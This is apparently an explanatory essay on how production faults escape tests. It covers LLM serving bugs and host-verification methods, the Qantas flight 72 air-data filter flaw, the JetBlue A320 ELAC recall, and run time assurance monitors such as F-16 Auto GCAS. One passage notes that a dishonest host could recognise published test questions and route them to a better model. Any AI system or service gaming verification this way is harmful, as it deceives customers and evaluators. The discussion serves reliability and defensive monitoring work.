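Anthropic normally tested Claude's outputs by running benchmarks and safety evaluations and trying the model by hand, and it released changes to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic explains that the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word in the middle of a solution may still reach the right final answer, and benchmarks often score only that answer.

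The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that Claude normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right, and that misrouting affects 0.8% of requests. Eight questions go to the wrong servers. If four of those answers change from right to wrong, the score drops by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is

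√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, so the drop would disappear in the noise.

User reports exposed all three faults. The reports began in early August, when Anthropic could not distinguish them from ordinary complaints, and led to an investigation only late in the month. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

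Besides reversing the faulty changes, Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, even though it is slightly less efficient. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This last step matters most for misrouting, because a test that bypasses the production routing software cannot detect a mistake in it.

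### Later incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

User complaints also prompted OpenAI to investigate Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures had shown a problem. The team found no single large cause. A bug in the code that picks tokens had made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also did slightly worse than the rest on the same evaluations, and OpenAI removed it. But the team attributed part of the trouble to changes in how people used the tool, such as long conversations that the software had to summarise repeatedly. Complaints are therefore noisy evidence too, and OpenAI made them more useful by linking each one to the hardware that produced the answer.

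Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another episode, in the spring of 2026, to three changes in the company's products and reports that the underlying model service was unaffected. One of these changes, released on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept doing so at every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

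In a second change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after its release and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every such change to Claude Code.

The remaining change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It knew from its tests that quality would fall slightly, but misjudged whether users would accept that in exchange for speed. It reversed the change on 7 April because users preferred better answers.

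In August 2026, ChatGPT sent some requests to the wrong model. A subscriber started a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, after finding in the browser's network log that GPT-5.5-mini had answered a request for GPT-5.6 Pro. Another user there reported that the interface still displayed the name of the selected model. According to another forum post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes to the smaller model.

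A simple program could have compared the two model names in each record. It would have needed to allow for legitimate substitutions, such as when a customer reaches a usage limit, but the user who posted *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* had received no notice of a substitution. This output check would cover only one property, the model's name, so it would not detect the right model running badly.

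### Comparing hosts of the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the same model as a service. Outsiders can then test the servers by sending the same requests to several hosts and comparing the results.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this for its Kimi K2 models after users complained about tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks another program to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests. It measures how many tool calls have a valid format, and how closely the host agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to make one. The agreement score is

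2 × (requests where both make a call) / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

Moonshot's service does not agree perfectly with itself, because the model's output is partly random. Repeated runs averaged 84%, so the company treats anything above 80% as acceptable. These are some of its results from November 2025 for one version of the model:

| Host | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
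| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Groq's calls all had a valid format, so Groq would have passed a test of format alone, but it differed noticeably from Moonshot in when it made calls. Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, but it has published its method and half of the test requests, so others can repeat much of the work.

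The differences need not mean that a host has secretly installed a cheaper model. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the website of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes an investigation of Kimi K2's poor tool calling on vLLM. The post recommends versions of the model with a corrected chat template, which converts a conversation into the format that the model expects. The programmer Simon Willison reported a similar case, in which Microsoft's Azure scored lower than other hosts of a different open-weight model because an old version of vLLM ignored the setting for how much the model should reason and treated every request as "medium".

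Moonshot AI later released a wider set of tests, each aimed at particular faults. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that one test uses mathematics problems that require long answers, because short answers can hide errors in the server's working memory or damage from storing the weights with fewer bits. Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Several methods from 2026 need much less computation because they compare patterns of answers instead of checking whether each answer is correct. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) repeatedly asks a suspect service and a trusted one simple questions with a few possible answers, then compares how often each answer appears. For example, if the trusted service picks "heads" 60 times in 100 and the suspect one picks it 35 times, a difference this large would arise by chance less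 than once in a thousand tests. Miao combines the evidence from many questions into one result. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's choice between tools that do the same job.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tested many hosts of two open-weight models for only about $30 in fees. It also simulated hosts that use a different model for some of their answers, which is close to what happened by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures the worst runs as well as the average, because a host can look normal on short answers and still go badly wrong in some long tasks.

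The differences these tests detect may be harmless. Miao found that changing a service's settings could make it fail a test even when the model was the same. The tests also need a trustworthy reference. In August 2025, two of the three Claude faults affected Anthropic's own service but not the cloud platforms that also offer the model. A test that used Anthropic's service as its reference might have found a difference, but it would have flagged the healthy host as faulty.

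### Known questions and their limits

Sending questions with known answers to production servers, as Anthropic decided to do, checks the output itself. The expected answers do not come from the server, and the questions can pass through the same routing software as users' requests. But the check covers only the questions it contains. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only after a user had been away for an hour, so a test that always started a new session would have missed it however often it ran.

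A fault that affects few requests may also miss the test questions by luck. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of 50 independent questions goes there is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

One bad answer is enough to reveal a fault if the symptom is unmistakable, such as Thai characters in an English answer. When answers are only slightly worse, engineers need to test many more questions to detect the change. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, the score must change by about 13.8 percentage points to count as statistically significant. With 350 tasks the threshold is 4.8 points, and with 1,400 it is 2.3. Halving the threshold takes roughly four times as many tasks, so detecting the 0.4-point drop in the earlier example would take about 46,000.

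More testing costs money and occupies servers that users need. Huang and colleagues warn that frequent probes can make an already struggling system worse. A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions, especially published ones, and send them to a better model than the one it gives customers.

Even a very large set of questions only gives an estimate of how often the service goes wrong. It does not check a particular user's answer, and most open-ended requests have no quick test like the one for matrix multiplication. If the service answers all 50 questions correctly at noon, a user's request a minute later may still reach a different server, in a batch whose size triggers the compiler bug.

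## Qantas flight 72 and the Airbus A320 recall of 2025

Airliners carry three sets of many important sensors, so their flight computers can compare live readings many times a second instead of relying on occasional tests. An Airbus A330 with this protection still dived twice on 7 October 2008 because one of its three sensor units gave false readings.

Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the accident almost second by second. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when the autopilot disconnected. The pilots began to receive warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. Two minutes later, the nose dropped. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once,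 but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet before he could start climbing back. While the crew were working through fault messages, the aircraft dived again, less steeply. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

That dive threw almost everyone who was unbelted against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

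### False data marked as valid

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units. The air data part of each unit supplies quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the inertial part tracks the aircraft's orientation and movement. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

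Just before the autopilot disconnected, the processor in unit 1 began to attach the label of one quantity to the value of another. For example, it might send out an altitude value labelled as an angle of attack. Most of the air data remained correct, but false values lasting less than a second appeared intermittently. The unit repeatedly reported an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the real angle was about 2 degrees.

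The unit also attaches a validity marker to each value, and the flight computers ignore anything marked invalid. Unit 1 detected that its inertial data were wrong, marked nearly all of them invalid and warned the pilots, but it sent the false air data marked as valid.

The unit had extensive built-in tests, most of which ran continuously. They covered its memory, power supply, processor arithmetic, sensor inputs and data connections, among other things. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had estimated what share of failures the tests would detect.

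| Part of the unit | Estimated share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Processor module | 98.5% |
| Power supply | 96.0% |
| Inertial input and output module | 94.8% |
| Air data input and output module | 94.5% |
| Monitor module | 92.1% |
| Whole unit | 93.5% |

The fault almost certainly arose in the processor module, which had the best figure.

These percentages are diagnostic coverage. To calculate them, Northrop Grumman's engineers listed the unit's components, the ways each could fail, how often they expected each failure to happen and whether a test would detect it. For the processor module, they predicted 6.34 detected failures and 0.10 undetected ones per million flight hours. Neither number included kinds of failure missing from the list, such as frequent false spikes.

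The analysis did include a broad category called "indeterminate output", in which a value could be anything. For angle of attack, it predicted 0.11 undetected failures of this kind per million flight hours. The ATSB knows of three occurrences of the spike fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, or about 0.02 per million, so the unit seems to have failed less often than predicted. But the prediction did not show Airbus that false values might come and go within seconds, and the flight computers turned out to be vulnerable to exactly that pattern.

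### What the built-in tests checked

Four of the tests might have been expected to catch a false angle of attack.

| Test | What it did | Why it did not stop the spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Checked that each value was within permitted limits | The angle-of-attack spikes were within the limits, and the fault arose after this test had run |
| Comparison with pitch | In level cruise, compared the angle of attack with the angle of the aircraft's nose | It needed inertial data, which the unit had marked invalid, and it could only produce a maintenance message |
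| Comparison with the other units | Looked for a difference of more than 3 degrees | It ran only during take-off and could only produce a maintenance message |
| Wraparound | Sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros and read it back | It tested the transmitters and receivers, and did not look at the real flight data |

The two comparisons were output checks, but they were not designed to withhold a false value or warn the pilots. Even if they had detected one in time, they would only have logged a message for the maintenance staff.

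The wraparound test probably did detect something, because a maintenance message about the air data appeared as soon as the spikes began. But the test would alert the pilots only if it failed three times in a row on all eight air data connections, and it seems to have failed on only some of them.

The ATSB found no evidence that any test had failed to work as designed. It also considered it impractical to test every step of the unit's processing, because the extra complexity could have made the unit slower and less reliable.

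### A fault that disappeared after a restart

The unit worked normally after it was switched off and on again. Investigators checked its software and tested its hardware under heat, cold, vibration and electromagnetic interference, sometimes beyond the relevant standards, and found no fault.

The unit had behaved the same way on this aircraft two years earlier. During a flight from Hong Kong to Perth on 12 September 2006, the pilots received a stream of false warnings for half an hour. They then noticed a faint, flickering fault light and switched off the air data part of unit 1, which ended the warnings. After landing, maintenance staff tested the unit, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service.

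The ATSB thinks there were good reasons not to investigate further in 2006. Equipment faults are fairly common on modern aircraft, an aircraft with three units can normally fly safely when one fails, and the flight controls had not been affected. That seems fair given what the staff knew, but the unit probably had a hardware weakness that the maintenance test could not reveal, and it stayed in service because it passed.

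A third occurrence, on 27 December 2008, involved another Qantas A330 and a different unit with a similar serial number. Because only two of more than 8,000 units had shown the fault, and those two had components from the same or adjacent batches, the ATSB suspected a marginal weakness in a small number of units. Something must also have triggered the fault. Investigators judged software bugs, broken hardware and radio interference, including from a naval transmitter near Learmonth, to be unlikely triggers, but they could not rule out radiation.

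### Bit flips caused by radiation

Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere produce showers of fast neutrons, which are much denser at cruising altitude than on the ground. A neutron that hits a computer chip can release enough electric charge to flip a stored bit. The chip usually suffers no lasting damage, so a test the next day finds nothing. This makes a radiation fault harder to trace than the chip defects found in data centres, where the faulty part remains faulty. Neither of the two affected units had error-correcting codes to protect the memory in its processor module.

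Northrop Grumman calculated that a unit of this version would suffer one such bit flip about every 51,000 hours. At that rate, about 2,500 would occur in 128 million hours of operation. If radiation caused the spikes, the hit must therefore have been of a very rare kind, or of a kind that causes spikes only in an unusually sensitive unit.

There is little experimental evidence on whether radiation was the trigger. In 2005, while investigating a different fault, the manufacturer had exposed several units to neutrons. Some shut down and one suffered corrupted software, but none produced data spikes. Only one test run used the type of processor module found in the affected units, and the neutrons were at the low end of the high-energy range. An expert told the ATSB that the best approach was to expose the affected units themselves to a broad range of neutron energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman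 did not think this worthwhile, partly because more common faults might stop the unit before a rare one appeared. The ATSB concluded that it had too little evidence to estimate how likely radiation was to have been the trigger, which remains unknown.

### How the filter let a false value through

In addition to the units' own tests, the aircraft's three primary flight computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. They filtered out almost all of the false values on flight 72. During the 2006 flight, they had handled half an hour of spikes with no reported effect on the aircraft's path.

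In simplified form, each computer processed the readings as follows:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, it compared the three readings. It normally used the average of readings 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change.
2. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading of the three, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any reading differed too much for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If this was unit 1 or 2, it used the average of the two remaining readings once the hold had ended.
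4. If the false reading stopped sooner, the computer kept using the unit. At the end of the hold, it accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with reading 3 or limiting the change.

A single short spike did no harm, because it was over before the hold ended. If a reading stayed wrong, the computer rejected the unit. But the computer could accept a second short spike if it was present exactly when the hold ended, 1.2 seconds after the first spike began.

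Airbus simulated the first dive and found that this pattern reproduced the elevator movements in the flight recorder:

| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

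The jump comes from taking the average of a true and a false reading:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The limit on the rate of change was meant to soften sudden errors, but once the computer was using the false value, the limit also prevented it from returning to 2.3 degrees at once.

An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean that the aircraft was in serious danger of stalling, and the computers had two ways to respond. One was a protection against stalling, which could move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 4 degrees. The other compensated for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and could add 6 degrees. Both acted together:

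4 + 6 = 10 degrees of nose-down elevator

They remained active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to a simpler control mode without the stall protection, leaving only the 6 degrees.

### Why the filter did not use the middle reading

The usual way to combine three readings is to take the middle one. If readings 2 and 3 are both about 2.3 degrees, the middle reading stays at about 2.3 degrees whatever unit 1 sends. The A330 used this method for most quantities, but the placement of the sensors made it a problem for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the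 middle reading wrong even though the left sensor is correct.

Something similar happened in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design. The sensors on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the good unit. Airbus then redesigned the filter and introduced the hold. It judged that the aircraft could use a remembered value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so it required the computers to take in a new value before starting another hold. That requirement made sense, but it also allowed a false value to enter unchecked at that moment.

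### Two channels with the same specification

Each flight computer also had its own checker. Its command channel calculated how the elevators should move, and its monitor channel repeated the calculation and compared the results. The channels had separate processors, memories and power supplies, and different teams wrote their software. If the channels disagreed by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, another computer took over the task.

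This arrangement can catch a broken processor or a coding mistake made by one team. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flawed filter. Both channels therefore held the value at 2.3 degrees, then accepted a value of about 26 degrees and commanded a dive. The E-Gas concept for engine computers has the same weakness when its two levels of software share a wrong requirement.

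The channels disagreed only because of timing. Airbus had deliberately left their clocks unsynchronised so that they would sample the data at slightly different moments. If the monitor's hold ended a few hundredths of a second after the command channel's, the command channel would already be lowering the nose while the monitor's calculations were still for level flight. The two would also differ slightly as the false value faded. On flight 72, these differences lasted long enough to trigger a fault message, but only after the dive had begun.

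Computer 1 then lost control of the elevators, and computer 2 took over with the same filter. The second dive followed less than three minutes after the first. In Airbus's simulation, it required at least four spikes and two holds. Further disagreements put the system into the simpler control mode, which the ATSB expected to prevent more dives of the same size. The comparison was therefore of some use, even though it had misidentified the problem and the fault messages named the flight computers, which were following their specification. A message that the air data from unit 1 had failed appeared only half an hour after the spikes began. The ATSB concluded that the pilots could not reasonably have known to switch off the air data part of unit 1 before the first dive.

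### A hazard that stayed within its permitted rate

In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen that a false high angle of attack could cause a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But it identified only one way this could happen, which was if two units sent false data at the same time. Airbus had considered a single steadily drifting reading and isolated spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle any failure of one unit.

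One can argue that the system was still safe enough. European certification guidance sorted failures by severity. A "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft, had to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A "hazardous" one, which could seriously injure or kill a small proportion of the people on board, could occur at up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown for more than 28 million hours with one such accident:

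1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The ATSB therefore found that the flaw caused failures no more often than the rules permit for a hazardous failure. No design process can remove every hazard, and it is reasonable to tolerate more frequent failures when their consequences are less severe.

The classification also has good support. The elevator movement on flight 72 was close to the largest that the two mechanisms could produce. The compensation for high speed does not operate during an approach, and below 500 feet the stall protection responds too slowly for such short spikes to trigger it. In simulations of a dive just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. After the accident, Airbus and the European regulator confirmed that the failure was hazardous rather than catastrophic. Still, the ATSB mentions that flight 72 could have gone worse if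 cabin crew had been using heavy service carts or a pilot had overreacted.

The calculated rate is very uncertain because it is based on one accident. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the true rate could have been twice the limit. The 28 million hours also include aircraft with units from another manufacturer, which have no record of this fault, so the rate for the affected manufacturer's units alone would be higher. Airbus had also set itself a stricter target for this failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the observed rate was 36 times that.

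More importantly, nobody could have made this calculation before the accident. Airbus had approved the filter because it wrongly believed that one faulty unit could not cause a dive. The low accident rate depended largely on how rarely the units produced spikes. The ATSB classed the flaw as a "significant safety issue", even though the rate was permitted.

### What Airbus and Northrop Grumman changed

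Within about a week of the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off both parts of a unit if its inertial part reported a fault. The procedure relied on the built-in tests, which could not detect the false air data but did detect the inertial errors that came with it. During the December 2008 occurrence, the pilots followed the new instructions and switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Regulators made the procedure mandatory.

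Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold. The new filter still averages readings 1 and 2, but adds further checks that the three readings agree. It also tracks each reading over time and rejects a unit whose angle of attack repeatedly jumps. ATSB (2011), which closed the issue, states that incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects the result. Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed other quantities and found some lesser weaknesses, all of which could take effect only if one unit was already out of action.

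Improving the unit's built-in tests proved harder. Northrop Grumman tried comparing the labels and values the unit should send with those it sent. This would have addressed the fault directly, but the comparison interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks. The company instead made the wraparound test more sensitive. Two failures in a row on two connections now make the affected part of the unit stop transmitting, which brings the unit closer to failing silent. The test is now more likely to detect another spike fault, but detection is not guaranteed because the test still uses dummy data.

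The ATSB advises designers to assume that such units can produce new patterns of false data. For safety-critical functions, it recommends systematically examining different inputs in every mode, especially when the system moves from one mode to another. It believes this would probably have exposed the filter's flaw. Examining a whole flight control system this way would be a lot of work, but the filter was small. It had a normal mode, a hold and a return to normal, and an engineer who asked what a false reading would do at each point might have found the flaw without knowing why a unit would send one.

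### JetBlue flight 1230

The smaller Airbus A320 processes angle of attack differently, without the hold, so the flaw behind flight 72 did not affect it. On 30 October 2025, however, an A320 also pitched down without a command from its pilots. JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

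Suspicion soon fell on an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. The A320 has two, and JetBlue reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration that the second was faulty, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), cites preliminary information from the US authorities that the nose dropped for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It says this "likely occurred" while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. If so, the trouble began, as on flight 72, while the aircraft was moving between two modes of operation, though the two incidents may not be alike in other ways.

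On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace or modify ELACs that had version L104. European and US regulators made this mandatory the same day. Airlines had to install an earlier version, L103+, before an affected aircraft could carry passengers again. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

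#### What investigators have and have not established

The NTSB has not determined the cause. Its preliminary report, released in January 2026, states that Airbus's assessment identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor", and that the investigation is continuing. In April, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which also cites Airbus's preliminary assessment and describes a malfunction of the L104 version as a possible factor. It adds that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Neither document mentions radiation.

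Airbus linked the event to intense solar radiation that could corrupt flight control data. The magazine Flying described this as a possible cause. Dewi Daniels, a software safety specialist, has suggested that cross-checks were missing, but presents this as a guess.

These explanations could all be partly right. A particle from the sun might flip a bit, and the software might fail to detect the change. Going back to L103+ would then make sense, because software can detect or tolerate the errors that particles cause, even though it cannot keep the particles out of a computer. The recall does not prove this, because regulators may order a return to an earlier version as a precaution while the cause is still uncertain.

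Passengers have sued Airbus, according to AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch*. The aircraft's ELACs went to Thales in France, where NTSB investigators attended the examination. If radiation did flip a bit, the computers may have worked correctly when the engineers tested them.

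## Collision monitors on fighter jets and driverless cars

On Qantas flight 72, an automatic protection against stalling overrode a captain who was flying correctly. The F-16 fighter also has a system that can override its pilot, to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It has saved at least a dozen aircraft, and its designers were careful to claim that it protects against only that danger.

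### Safe states and a backup controller

The F-16's system is an example of run time assurance, in which a checker watches a machine as it operates and replaces commands that would make it unsafe. In a common form, the Simplex architecture, the doer issues the commands and may be a human pilot or a neural network. A monitor predicts whether each command would leave enough room for a recovery, and if not, it hands control to a simple backup controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

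The monitor must therefore tell a machine that is safe from one that merely hasn't crashed yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the states that break no safety rule the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller set inside it, from which the machine can go on obeying the rules indefinitely. A car heading for a wall stays in the constraint set until it touches the wall. If it is x metres away, moving at speed v, and can brake at a, it is in the safe set only if

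v² ≤ 2 × a × x

If a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and a wall is 30 metres away, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 6 × 30), or about 19 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the car has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop before the wall.

For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. For a more complicated one, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second:

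1. It predicts where the doer's command would take the machine one step from now.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point.
3. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the machine can stay indefinitely, such as parked or circling at a safe height, the monitor accepts the command.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

If the machine is in a safe state now, every command the checker accepts leads to another safe state, from which the backup controller can keep it safe. The machine therefore stays safe even if the doer is malicious. Developers can also change the doer without repeating the proof, although a checker that covers only some dangers may become less useful as the doer learns.

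The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- The machine starts in a safe state.
- The monitor has accurate information about the machine and its surroundings.
- The model used for the predictions matches the real machine closely enough.
- The monitor finishes its calculations in time, and the backup controller and actuators work.

Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model, as the delivery robot's braking did on wet leaves.

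Designers can allow for this by calculating all the states the machine might reach, given a range of possible errors. Musau and colleagues did this for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their monitor switches to the safety controller if the region the car might reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another car might reach. The calculation treats the other car's speed and direction as constant for a short time, so a sudden swerve by that car could still cause a collision.

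Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the rules the designers wrote down. A monitor that only keeps a car away from walls will not stop it from running a red light. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run time assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system's safety, and they still want some confidence in the doer itself.

### Backup controllers that nobody has verified

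The original Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. That proof can be difficult when the machine's dynamics are complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement by checking the backup controller's plans as the machine runs.

At each step, the backup controller takes the doer's next command and proposes a complete plan that begins with it. For a car, the plan might be to carry on for a tenth of a second, then pull over and stop. A decision module checks whether the whole plan is safe. If it is, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command, which is the doer's. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the module continues with the last plan that passed. As long as the first stored plan is safe and the module checks correctly,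 the machine always has a safe plan to follow, even if the backup controller is a neural network that sometimes gives wrong answers.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which 15 F-16s, controlled by neural networks, crossed a circle at the same time. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

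A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the doer would never have control. The group therefore also proves that the doer keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup controller always finds it, and the module accepts every safe plan.

The black-box version changes which parts need verification, but it still needs an accurate model. A plan to stop at the roadside counts as safe only if it works for every disturbance in the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that another car will stop there first, the module may store a plan that ends in a collision. Checking plans at run time also takes more computation than using a switch whose boundary was computed in advance.

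### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

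#### The trigger and the recovery

Auto GCAS uses GPS and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain, the system takes control. Its only manoeuvre is to roll to wings level and pull up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

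This is the Simplex architecture with a human pilot as the doer. Because there is only one manoeuvre, engineers could verify it beforehand and the flight computer can predict it quickly. Pilots also learn to fly this manoeuvre themselves, which helped them trust it.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

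#### The record of saves

The US Air Force finished testing the system in 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives a newer count of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business. Lockheed Martin developed the system with AFRL and NASA, and will supply it for Israel's F-16s.

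Both counts come from organisations with an interest in the system, and counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened. The Arizona case leaves little doubt, because the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The counts are strong evidence that Auto GCAS prevents crashes, but they do not show what share of impending crashes it prevents.

The F-35 has had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

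#### What it leaves out

AFRL attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths to ground collisions. A perfect version of Auto GCAS would therefore have left about half of the losses. Collisions between aircraft account for about 24%, and the system does nothing to prevent them. Even ground collisions have exceptions. Auto GCAS does not intervene when

- the aircraft is landing or refuelling in the air
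- it is flying too slowly, or at too high an angle of attack, for the recovery
- the pilot has switched the system off
- a component that supports the system has failed.

Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection.

The system relies on the GPS position, the inertial navigation data, the terrain map and its own prediction of how the aircraft will respond, and an error in any of these could be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example that a failed inertial navigation unit must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests look for such failures so that the system can avoid acting on bad data. This is a sensible use of health checks, because they protect the checker from bad inputs and nobody treats a pass as proof that the pilot is flying safely. The tests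 can still miss a fault, as the air data unit's tests did on flight 72.

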